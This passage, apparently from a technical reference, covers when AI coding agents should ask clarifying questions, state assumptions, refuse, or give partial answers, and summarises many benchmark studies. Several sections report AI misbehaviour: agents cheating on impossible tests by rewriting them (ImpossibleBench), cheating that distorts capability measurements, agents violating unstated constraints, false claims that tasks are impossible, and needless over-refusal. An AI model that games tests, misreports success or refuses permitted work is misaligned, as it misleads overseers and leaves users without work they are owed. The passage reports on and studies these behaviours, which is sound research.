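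Some gaps are also easier to miss than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what three coding agents worked out before writing code with a checked list of what they needed to know. All three covered the user's intent and the scope of the change best. Averaged over six models, Codex covered only 42% of the points about code structure and 42% of those about what the data means. Whether a blank row counts as a row is a question about what the data means.

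### Differences between gaps, models and harnesses

An agent that doesn't know the goal of a task often gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told about a restriction can carry on without noticing anything wrong. In October 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues measured this difference in *AM-BENCH* on 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. They wrote a complete version of each task and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing.

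The team tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each ran in four harnesses, which are the programs that assemble a model's context and run its tools. The table gives averages over all 20 combinations.

| Missing information | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Did both | Did both, if the user had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
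| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When a request left out a constraint, the agents completed as many tasks as before but broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs. In one scheduling task, for instance, the shortened request omitted a ban on accessing secret material. Answering the agents' questions would have helped little because they seldom asked any.

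The agents in this experiment received no replies, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask counts as a failure in the third column. For the last column, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. This assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the delay does no harm, so the true gains would probably be smaller.

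How often an agent asked for clarification depended heavily on the harness. With the same five models, NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete information, while the other three harnesses asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. The choice of harness changed the rate more than the choice of model did, although nearly all of the harness effect came from NullClaw. The harness's effect on success also varied by model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. An operator should therefore measure how often the whole system asks, because a rate measured for the model alone may not hold for the system.

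### Whether the answer would change the program

Most requests leave dozens of details open, and few of them are worth a question. The user who reported the export bug might want every row in the file, or might be happy for the March release to leave out blank rows at the end. An agent can write a program for each reading and run both on the same tables:

| Rows in the table | Program that writes every row | Program that omits blank rows at the end |
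|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob | Ann, Bob | Ann, Bob |
| Ann, blank, Bob | Ann, blank, Bob | Ann, blank, Bob |
| Ann, Bob, blank | Ann, Bob, blank | Ann, Bob |

The answer to "Should the file keep blank rows at the end?" would change the file produced from the third table. The agent could also ask whether "last row" means the newest row or the bottom one. But if the export always writes rows in the order users added them, the newest row is the bottom one, so the question wastes the user's time because both readings give the same file for every table.

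Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, automated this comparison in October 2026. Their method has five steps:

1. The model lists questions that the request leaves open, with two plausible answers to each, until two rounds in a row add nothing new.
2. It drops questions that don't concern required behaviour and questions that the request already answers. To count a question as answered, it must cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other.
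3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if at least two of the three programs for one answer agree on an output, at least two for the other answer agree on a different output, and both results come from the same input.
5. It asks the most useful question that remains, then uses the reply to decide whether to ask another.

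Writing three programs for each answer reduces the effect of coding errors. If one of the three programs that should write every row has an off-by-one error, a majority vote discards its output. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, compares several programs written from the same request, so it can misclassify a coding error as an ambiguity.

The fourth step can still discard a good question. If none of the seven inputs ends with a blank row, the two export programs will produce identical outputs. Comparing outputs also ignores differences in speed or readability that the user might care about.

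The researchers tested the method on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. The benchmark lists the key questions for each incomplete task. Averaged over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45% of CONTRA's questions matched a new key question, and they covered 38% of the key questions. When the researchers simply prompted the models to ask or write code, the figures were 42% and 19%. With this simple prompt, GPT-5.5 asked especially few questions. 59% of them matched a key question, but they covered only 15% of the key questions.

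Better questions barely improved the code. On the incomplete tasks, GPT-5.5's programs passed the tests 64.6% of the time with CONTRA and 62.5% with the simple prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 57.3% and 56.1%. GPT-5.5 solved most of the tasks while leaving 85% of the key questions unasked. Unless the tests didn't depend on the answers, it must often have guessed correctly what the user wanted. CONTRA checks whether two answers lead to different programs, but how useful a question is also depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong. Asking may help little if nearly every user would give the same answer, even if the other answer would lead to a very different program.

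The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten candidate questions can require 60 programs before the user sees one. A faster version checks each question only when the agent is about to ask it, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. Its questions were about as good for three of the models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, fell from 50% to 36%.

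### Questions the user can answer

A question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer, even if the answer would change the result. The person who reported the export bug probably can't explain how the code works, but they can probably send a file with a row missing.

In *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied which information matters and which questions users can answer. They started with 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified and removed up to three kinds of information from each. Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, solved 43.8% of the original issues and 23.7% of a sample of 700 incomplete versions.

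The researchers then used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of information contributed to success. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding one kind of information over different combinations of the others. Information about the error, such as an error message or a description of the wrong output, scored highest at 0.18, followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.10) and a description of the expected behaviour (0.06). The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is only approximate.

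Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that users don't necessarily leave out the information that matters most, but their evidence is contradictory. According to their table of 112 especially vague issues, 65% lacked information about the error and 33% lacked the expected behaviour, but the text reverses these figures. If the table is right, the information users most often omit is also the most useful to ask for.

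A question counted as answerable by the user if the original issue contained the answer. This is a crude test, since people often know more than they write down, but the patterns are plausible. Answerable questions tended to be about a precise value or something the user could observe or copy, such as a stack trace or a version number. They also tended to cover one small thing at a time or name an action the user could carry out. Unanswerable questions were often about the program's internal state.

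The team used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions for a separate coding agent. GPT-5 played the user and took its answers from the original issue. On 250 incomplete issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% without asking anything and 41.6% when it had the complete text. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 wrote the questions, averaging 5.1 per issue, and 36.8% when CLARITI wrote them, averaging 3.0. CLARITI therefore did about as well as GPT-5, with a difference of only three solved issues, while asking 41% fewer questions.

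Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable by this test, so CLARITI got roughly one useful answer per issue and GPT-5 got nearly two. CLARITI may have compensated for getting fewer answers by asking about the error more often, in 26% of its questions compared with 10% for GPT-5. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked the user to find out whether the spaces were explicit characters or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing. On another issue, CLARITI asked nothing, and all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable.

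A simulated user doesn't get tired or have to find the log file, so the experiment can't show how much effort a real user would need to answer the questions. But it suggests that the agent should ask the export user for one affected file before asking anything about the code.

### When to ask

A user's answer helps less once the agent has built on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value, using 84 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks. They inserted the missing information themselves, rather than letting the agents ask for it, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed for the complete version of the task.

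The May 2026 paper tests GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark only, DeepSeek V3.2. A model counts as solving a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The table shows results for MCP-Atlas, where agents use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair code.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told at the start |
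|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

The clearest result is for goals on MCP-Atlas. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means the first or second action. An agent that learned the goal at that point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but halfway through the task the information had lost most of its value.

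Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information, such as which data source to use, stays useful until about halfway through a task. Their MCP-Atlas results only weakly support this. The gain was 13 percentage points when the information came 10% of the way through, but only 3 points at 30% and at 50%, or about one of the 28 model-task pairs. They also claim in the abstract that any clarification past the midpoint is worse than none. That happened with input information at 90% on MCP-Atlas, but on SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs and constraints still helped. However, some of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks needed only one action, so all five insertion points coincided, which makes timing look less important than it is.

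The researchers explain the losses with a simple bound. Let $V(t)$ be the value of receiving the information at time $t$, and $C(t)$ the share of actions so far that depended on it. Then

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

The bound treats those actions as irreversible. A coding agent can usually revert its edits, which may be another reason late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro.

In a separate test, three of the models could ask a simulated user questions at any point. Each ran 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information from TheAgentCompany, the third benchmark. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, which would be too late to ask about most missing goals on MCP-Atlas.

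The paper describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but a rate of 52% isn't excessive in itself, because every task had something missing. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, though their questions may have little to do with this difference. TheAgentCompany's tasks are so hard that agents with complete information solved at most 29% of them, and the timing of information about goals made no clear difference on these tasks.

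Asking before doing anything can also be a mistake, because the agent may be able to resolve the question itself. For example, a few minutes of reading the code might show that it doesn't matter which of the three exports drops the row. Reading doesn't commit the agent to anything, so the agent should wait to ask until just before the first action that depends on the answer. For the export bug, that will often be its first edit.

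### How often a deployed agent asks

Simulated users answer every question immediately, so records of real use are a valuable comparison. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's public API and its coding agent, Claude Code.

Two secondary accounts report that Claude Code asks for clarification "more than twice as often" on the hardest tasks, but they make different comparisons. *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a post by the software vendor Darwin AI, compares this with how often Claude Code asks on simple tasks. *Measuring agent autonomy*, an anonymous set of notes from jc-aiwiki, compares it with how often people interrupt Claude Code on complex tasks. Both could be true, and neither ratio gives the share of sessions in which Claude Code asks.

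According to Darwin AI, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%), because Claude seemed slow or stuck (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%). The interruption rate was about 5% for users with around ten sessions and 9% for experienced users, according to jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also approved more actions automatically, so they may have let the agent work and stepped in when something looked wrong.

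We can't tell from these figures whether Claude needed to ask its questions. When it asks a user to choose between two approaches, the choice might change the result, or both might produce the same file. Claude asked more questions on hard tasks, perhaps because it recognised its own uncertainty, or perhaps just because hard tasks leave more unsaid. The interruptions for missing context suggest that Claude sometimes lacked information it hadn't asked for, but users could only interrupt about gaps they noticed. If Claude guesses wrongly about blank rows and nobody opens the file, the session looks like a success.

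Anthropic could test whether a clarifying question was needed by rerunning the task without the user's answer and comparing the results. That would be easy for short coding tasks but much harder for work that depends on a user's private files or changes over several days.

### Proceeding on a stated assumption

A common objection to asking is that questions interrupt people, who may have delegated the task so that they could do something else. If an agent stops at midnight to ask how to handle blank rows, and the user would have accepted either answer, it needlessly loses a night of work. It could instead choose the more likely interpretation, tell the user, and make the choice easy to reverse.

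*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies agents that research a topic and write long answers. It sorts their behaviour into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, or showing no sign of having noticed the ambiguity. Stating an assumption takes less of the user's time than asking a question, but the agent still has to notice the ambiguity.

Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA for Claude Code that reports assumptions after the work is done. In their example, the agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The agent reported success. But Brotli support needed version 1.25 of another library, while Requests still accepted version 1.21.1, so some users would have kept the old formats without knowing why. The agent had also enabled every format the other library could detect, including one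 that nobody had requested.

The tool reported both points. For the second, it supplied a test that distinguishes the agent's choice from the alternative, and the developer can keep the test as a record of the decision. Coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, and the report added 90 seconds and $0.17.

Claude Code rarely explained its assumptions this fully by default. In September 2026, the researchers ran it with Claude Opus 5 on 40 small changes to Python projects. Of the 70 decisions in its final replies, only 2 came with a statement of what the request had left open, what the agent chose and what else the user might have wanted. With the tool, 31 of 67 did. Claude Opus 5 also judged the replies, so these counts may be somewhat high.

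Whether to ask or assume depends on how likely the user is to read the note stating the agent's assumption. The earlier comparison used invented costs of 6 for the user's time on a question and 100 for a wrong patch. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user wants blank rows kept, reading a note costs 1, and changing the patch afterwards costs 4. If the user always reads the note, proceeding has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, compared with 6 for asking. If the user misses half of the wrong assumptions, the expected cost of proceeding rises to 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 4) = 11.4. Asking is better once the user misses more than about 22% of the wrong assumptions.

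Users are more likely to miss an assumption in a long list. Fang and colleagues' tool found 262 decisions in the 40 small changes, or between six and seven per change, and few people would read that many notes carefully every time. The agent should start with the assumptions that are most likely to be wrong or hardest to correct, and leave out those that wouldn't affect the result.

The agent should also ask first if its choice could do damage before anyone reads a note about it. For the export bug, it can keep the blank rows, put the choice in a single setting and mention it in the first line of its reply. But if the March release also deleted blank rows from the customer database, and the fix would write them back into live records, the agent should ask before applying it.

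## Refusing, or answering only in part

When the user can't supply what is missing and nobody else can take over, the agent has to decide whether its own answer is reliable enough to give, in full or in part.

### Answering above a threshold

In selective answering, a system scores its confidence on each request, answers those above a threshold and refuses the rest. Evaluators need to report coverage, the share of requests the system answers, alongside the error rate, because a system can avoid errors by answering one easy question and refusing everything else.

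Suppose a model faces ten questions. Its answers at 97%, 94%, 91%, 84%, 80% and 66% confidence are right, and those at 88%, 73%, 58% and 45% are wrong. The table shows what happens as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| 75% | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| 85% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 3 |
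| 90% | 3 | 0 | 0% | 3 |

A confidence threshold of 60% removes two errors and withholds no right answers. Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% increases the error rate among the answers given, because the model withholds two more right answers but still gives a wrong one it holds with 88% confidence. Removing every error takes a threshold of 90%, at which the model withholds half of its right answers.

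The error rate falls faster as the model refuses more questions if its confidence scores are good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The AUROC, which measures this ability, is 0.83 here. With a perfect ranking, the model could answer six questions without a mistake, while an uninformative ranking would leave its error rate near 40% however many it answered. Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold for answering by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of a refusal.

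### Setting a threshold on held-out data

An operator may prefer to promise that at most 5% of answers will be wrong. To set a threshold that meets this limit, the operator needs held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in building the system. Because an observed error rate just under 5% could be luck, the operator can require a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if the true error rate were 5% or more. That allows at most eight errors in 300 answered questions (2.7%), and none in 59.

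Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen one only looks good by chance. A simple remedy is to start with the strictest threshold, lower it one step at a time and stop at the first one that fails.

The same approach can limit needless refusals instead of errors. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a model's reasoning and stop the model when they become too frequent. To set the limit, they run the model on answerable problems and record the highest frequency each run reaches. With 99 runs and a 5% limit on needless stops, the threshold is the fifth-highest of those values. This step requires no examples of unanswerable questions, which helps because nobody can list every way a request might be vague. The researchers did need such examples to build the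 list of phrases, which they found by comparing models' reasoning on 400 maths problems and on unanswerable versions of them. The method doesn't limit how many of the remaining answers are wrong.

Both guarantees, like the one for cascades, assume that new requests resemble the old ones. Suppose 95% of the answers in the held-out set concern familiar exports, with an error rate of 2%, and 5% concern a new file format, with an error rate of 30%. The overall error rate is 3.4%. If a product release raises the new format's share to 40%, the error rate rises to 13.2%, even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Xie and colleagues say that real deployments rarely meet the assumption, so they tested their thresholds on problems that differed from the ones used to set them. An operator can't rely on one calibration for long, so they should keep grading a sample of recent answers.

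A confidence threshold also handles some unanswerable questions badly. If a user asks which line of the March release deleted the rows, and no line did, a model may still name one with high confidence. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal from detecting wrong answers. A system therefore needs a separate check on whether the question has an answer.

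### AbstentionBench

The largest test of whether models recognise such questions appeared in June 2025. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the reasons for abstaining into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
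- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the context lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intent is unclear

A user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers created three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems.

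AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 32B and several sizes of Llama 3.1. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

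Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on maths, where they answered the answerable problems more accurately. The reasoning models often invented details missing from the question, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for o1 were mixed.

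One possible cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. In Tülu 3, a series of open models, abstention dropped after the training stage that used such rewards. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model and added few needless abstentions.

In the benchmark, "abstention" has a broader meaning than in this reference. It includes clarifying questions, caveats and partial answers, so a high score doesn't show that a model chose the most useful of these. Most of the benchmark's questions lack information or have no answer, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model refuses answerable tasks that are too hard for it.

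### Results on newer models

The effect of reasoning training seems to have persisted. In September 2026, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* found a bigger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in their ordinary versions. The reasoning models also reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

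In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models at high reasoning effort in October 2026. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research, each with the option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response. The table shows five of the models. The refusal rates come from the paper, and the other columns are approximate values derived from its accuracy figures.

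| Model | Refused | Right | Wrong | Right among answers given | Refused with the right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 34% | 3% | 92% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 45% | 19% | 70% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 40% | 19% | 68% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 56% | 38% | 59% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 58% | 42% | 58% | 2% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every refusal in the first column as a false abstention, because the right answer was available. But a model that hasn't learned the finding should refuse, and Astra's refusals look fairly well chosen. It gave fewer right answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Sol's 42. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 25 for a refusal, as in the earlier comparison, Astra's average penalty is about 19 per question and Sol's is about 42. Sol would do better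 only if the penalty for a refusal were more than about 63% of the penalty for a wrong answer. Astra also shows that a strong reasoning model can refuse very readily.

The results in the last column, where the right option was removed, are less encouraging. A model that can reliably recall a finding should be able to detect that none of the options matches it, but refusals rose by only 5 percentage points on average over the eight models, and by 11 for Astra. If Astra refused the other questions as often as before, it chose a wrong option for roughly two thirds of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It may have answered as if one of the options had to be right. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the supposedly right answers may be wrong.

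Operators could run a rough test of their own system by asking it about things that don't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. A coding agent that confidently explains the settings of an imaginary library will probably also invent settings for an obscure real one.

### Refusals that the prompt produces

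A model may also refuse because the prompt offers that option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported this, and a revised version repeats the work on newer models. It tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems with provably true or false conclusions. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects.

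Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention, but the remark could also come from a model that is unsure and picks whatever option lets it avoid answering.

Their other main evidence is ambiguous in the same way. When they removed the extra option and asked again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had previously refused, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that knew the answers to a third of these problems and guessed the rest would score about the same. The 66% is also below the 75% threshold in the earlier example, so many of these refusals may have been sensible.

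However, when the models were asked why they had abstained, in at least 94.6% of cases they answered that the problem had no determinable answer, although every one of these problems had one. They did choose "Unknown" much more often on problems that really were undecidable. In the Gemma 4 family, the extra abstention that came with instruction tuning largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters, so the largest current models may be less affected.

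An operator who adds a "cannot determine" option to a form should run a sample of requests without it. If the model then correctly answers most of the requests it refused when the option was available, the option is probably causing needless refusals.

### Listing the required information before answering

An operator can have the model list what it would need to know, instead of asking it for one overall confidence score. Şenol (2026) calls this Chain-of-Self-Questioning in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*. In the main version, the model lists each piece of information the question requires and rates its confidence in each. If the average is at least 90%, it answers using the pieces it trusts. Otherwise it abstains. For the export bug, the list might include where the code writes the file, what the March release changed and whether a blank row counts as a row.

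In September 2026, Şenol tested this on 11 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, using 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The table compares it with step-by-step reasoning that always ends in an answer, and includes five models' results on 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Questions | Method | Answered | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Right among answers given |
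|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Always answer | 100% | 13.1% | 86.9% |
| Misconceptions | Self-questioning | 87.6% | 8.9% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary facts | Always answer | 100% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary facts | Self-questioning | 83.0% | 27.4% | 67.0% |

Some of the drop in wrong answers comes from answering fewer questions. Refusing 12.4% of the misconception questions at random would have cut wrong answers from 13.1% to about 11.5%, so better selection of which questions to refuse accounts for roughly the other 2.6 points.

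On average, each model abstained on about 100 of the 817 questions. It would have answered 69% of these correctly by reasoning step by step. The models therefore withheld about two right answers for each error they prevented, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a refusal. The method also takes three model calls per question instead of one.

An average can be high even when one essential fact is missing. If a model rates six pieces of information at 100% and a seventh at 30%, the average is 90% and the model answers, even if the question can't be answered without the seventh. In another version, the model marks which pieces are critical and refuses if any of them scores below 40%. This version made about as many errors as the main one and answered slightly fewer questions.

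Şenol didn't compare the method with asking for one confidence score and applying a threshold, so the experiment can't show whether the list itself helps. Without self-questioning, Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5 both answered about 89% of the misconception questions correctly. This is surprising for such different models and suggests that the test measures ability poorly at that level.

Even if the list doesn't improve the decision, it lets an agent tell the user why it abstained, for example because it doesn't know what changed in March.

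### What to say instead of a full answer

"I can't fix this" leaves the next person to start from nothing. Like a good handover note, a useful refusal says what the agent tried and what is missing. It also says which part of the work is reliable and who could do the rest. For the export bug, it might read:

> I haven't fixed the missing row. It disappears in about 1 export in 20, but only while another export is running, and the attached script reproduces it. I tried locking the file and flushing the buffer, and neither helped. I need the export server's log, which I don't have permission to read. The regression test is ready to use. Someone who maintains the export queue could probably finish this.

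An agent that has already made changes also has to deal with them. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a good fallback: reverting the changes, telling the user that the agent is stuck, and handing the task to a different model. Leaving two failed fixes in the code would make the maintainer's search harder than if the agent had done nothing.

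The reader of a refusal may be another agent. *EARS* (2026) points out that most methods assume the model will resolve the problem with the end user. A coordinating agent needs a reason it can act on. For example, a subagent may lack permission to read a log it needs. If it reports this, the coordinator can request access. If it reports only low confidence, the coordinator may instead send the task to a stronger model that can't read the log either.

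The example is a partial answer as well as a refusal because it includes the script and the test. A partial answer applies selective answering to the parts of a task. Suppose a report makes ten independent claims and the agent is 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are correct is only 60%, but withholding the report would also withhold nine or ten correct claims. The agent should deliver the claims it trusts and mark the gaps. This works less well when the parts depend on one another, since a fix based on a doubtful diagnosis is at least as doubtful as the diagnosis.

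The agent could also deliver the whole answer with a warning. Suppose it is 60% sure of its patch, and the loss is 100 for a wrong patch and 25 for a refusal. If the user heeds the warning, tests the patch at a loss of 10 and rejects it when it is wrong, the expected loss is 10 + 0.4 × 25 = 20. If the user ignores the warning, the expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Answering with a warning is therefore better than refusing only if the user heeds the warning more than 75% of the time. If the script and the test would save the maintainer 8, the loss from a partial answer is 25 − 8 = 17, which is lower than the loss from the whole answer even with a careful user.

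A warning works best when it is specific about what is uncertain. Users learn to skip "This may contain errors" because it applies to every patch, but a maintainer who reads "I haven't tested this with two exports running at once" knows what to test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Model Spec on August 18, 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) listed ways to reduce the impact of errors, including expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects and giving users the information to make their own decisions.

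Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, which says that it plays a crucial role in training. According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It must not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that this is its best. Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it must be open that it isn't helping.

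Letting a model withhold its reasons makes sense when it refuses to prevent harm, because an explanation might help someone get around the refusal. It would be a poor default when a task is beyond the model's reliable capacity, because knowing the reason helps the user decide what to do next.

### When an agent neither succeeds nor says so

An agent that can't complete a task may produce something that looks like success. With the export bug, it could edit the regression test to expect one fewer row. The tests would pass and the agent would report that it had fixed the bug.

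*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on coding tasks that they can't pass honestly. It uses existing tasks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification can't pass, so every pass means the agent violated it. On one set of altered repository tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The models' methods included rewriting the tests and redefining how the program compares values, so that a wrong output counted as equal to the expected one. Stronger models generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated far less when the researchers gave it a way to stop and flag the problem for a person.

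An explicit option to stop therefore gives an agent facing contradictory tests an alternative to cheating, a benefit that the experiments by Ling and colleagues don't capture. It may also lead a model to abandon some logic problems it could have solved, so an operator who adds this option should measure how often agents use it on tasks they could have completed.

Hidden cheating also distorts measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR reported that cheating had changed the measured time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR doesn't consider its figures robust. Suppose a model honestly completes half of its 16-hour tasks and passes another 20% of them by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the 50% horizon is 16 hours. With the success curve from earlier and a steepness $\beta$ of 0.9, leaving out the runs with cheating raises the horizon to 28 hours, and counting them as successes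 raises it to 41.

The same error can enter an agent's own record. If patches that passed by cheating count as successes, the agent's success rate on similar bugs will look too high, and it will seem able to attempt more of them safely than it can. An operator should inspect a sample of the passing patches before using them to set a threshold.

### The cost of refusing too often

A system can avoid almost all errors by refusing most requests, but then people stop using it or do the work themselves. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two small models tuned to abstain, Trust-Align 3B and 7B. Both abstained on about 89% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only about 43% of the answerable ones. Every other setup in the study attempted at least 78.7%.

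Whether those refusals were needless depends on what else could answer the questions. On the answerable questions that the 3B model refused, the other setups were right 65.7% of the time, while the same model without the tuning was right 43.2% of the time. If an error is twice as bad as a refusal, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. On these averages, the small model was right to refuse, but a system that could pass the questions to one of the other setups should have done so.

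A false claim that a task is impossible can do more damage than an ordinary refusal. The loss of 25 for refusing to fix the export bug applies if someone else then works on it. If the agent says that nobody can fix the bug, the user may give up and live with missing rows. If that raises the loss to 60, an attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 40%, rather than 75%. A model that falsely claims it can't do a task may also lead developers to conclude from a test that it lacks the ability.

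Models make such claims sincerely as well as deliberately. The models that Ling and colleagues tested, for example, abstained on solvable problems and blamed the problems. An agent can reduce the risk by reporting what it observed. "I ran the export 40 times and didn't see the fault" is accurate and helps the maintainer judge how much testing is left, while "there is no bug" may be false.

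## Choosing among the responses with one policy

To choose among decomposing, delegating, clarifying and refusing, an AI model needs to predict how well each would work, not only whether its own attempt would fail.

### Predicting failure and choosing a remedy

In August 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, measured how much harder the second prediction is than the first. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, work on 4,181 competition maths problems under four procedures:

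- direct solving, in one attempt
- self-correction, in which the model revises its own answer over several rounds
- a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all played by the same model
- group deliberation, in which several agents running on the model share candidate answers and approve one another's

The table shows results on the 423 held-out test problems. In the last column, the cheapest procedure for a problem is the one with the lowest average cost among those that worked.

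| Procedure | Solved | Average tokens | Cheapest that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solving | 56.3% | 18,200 | 56.3% |
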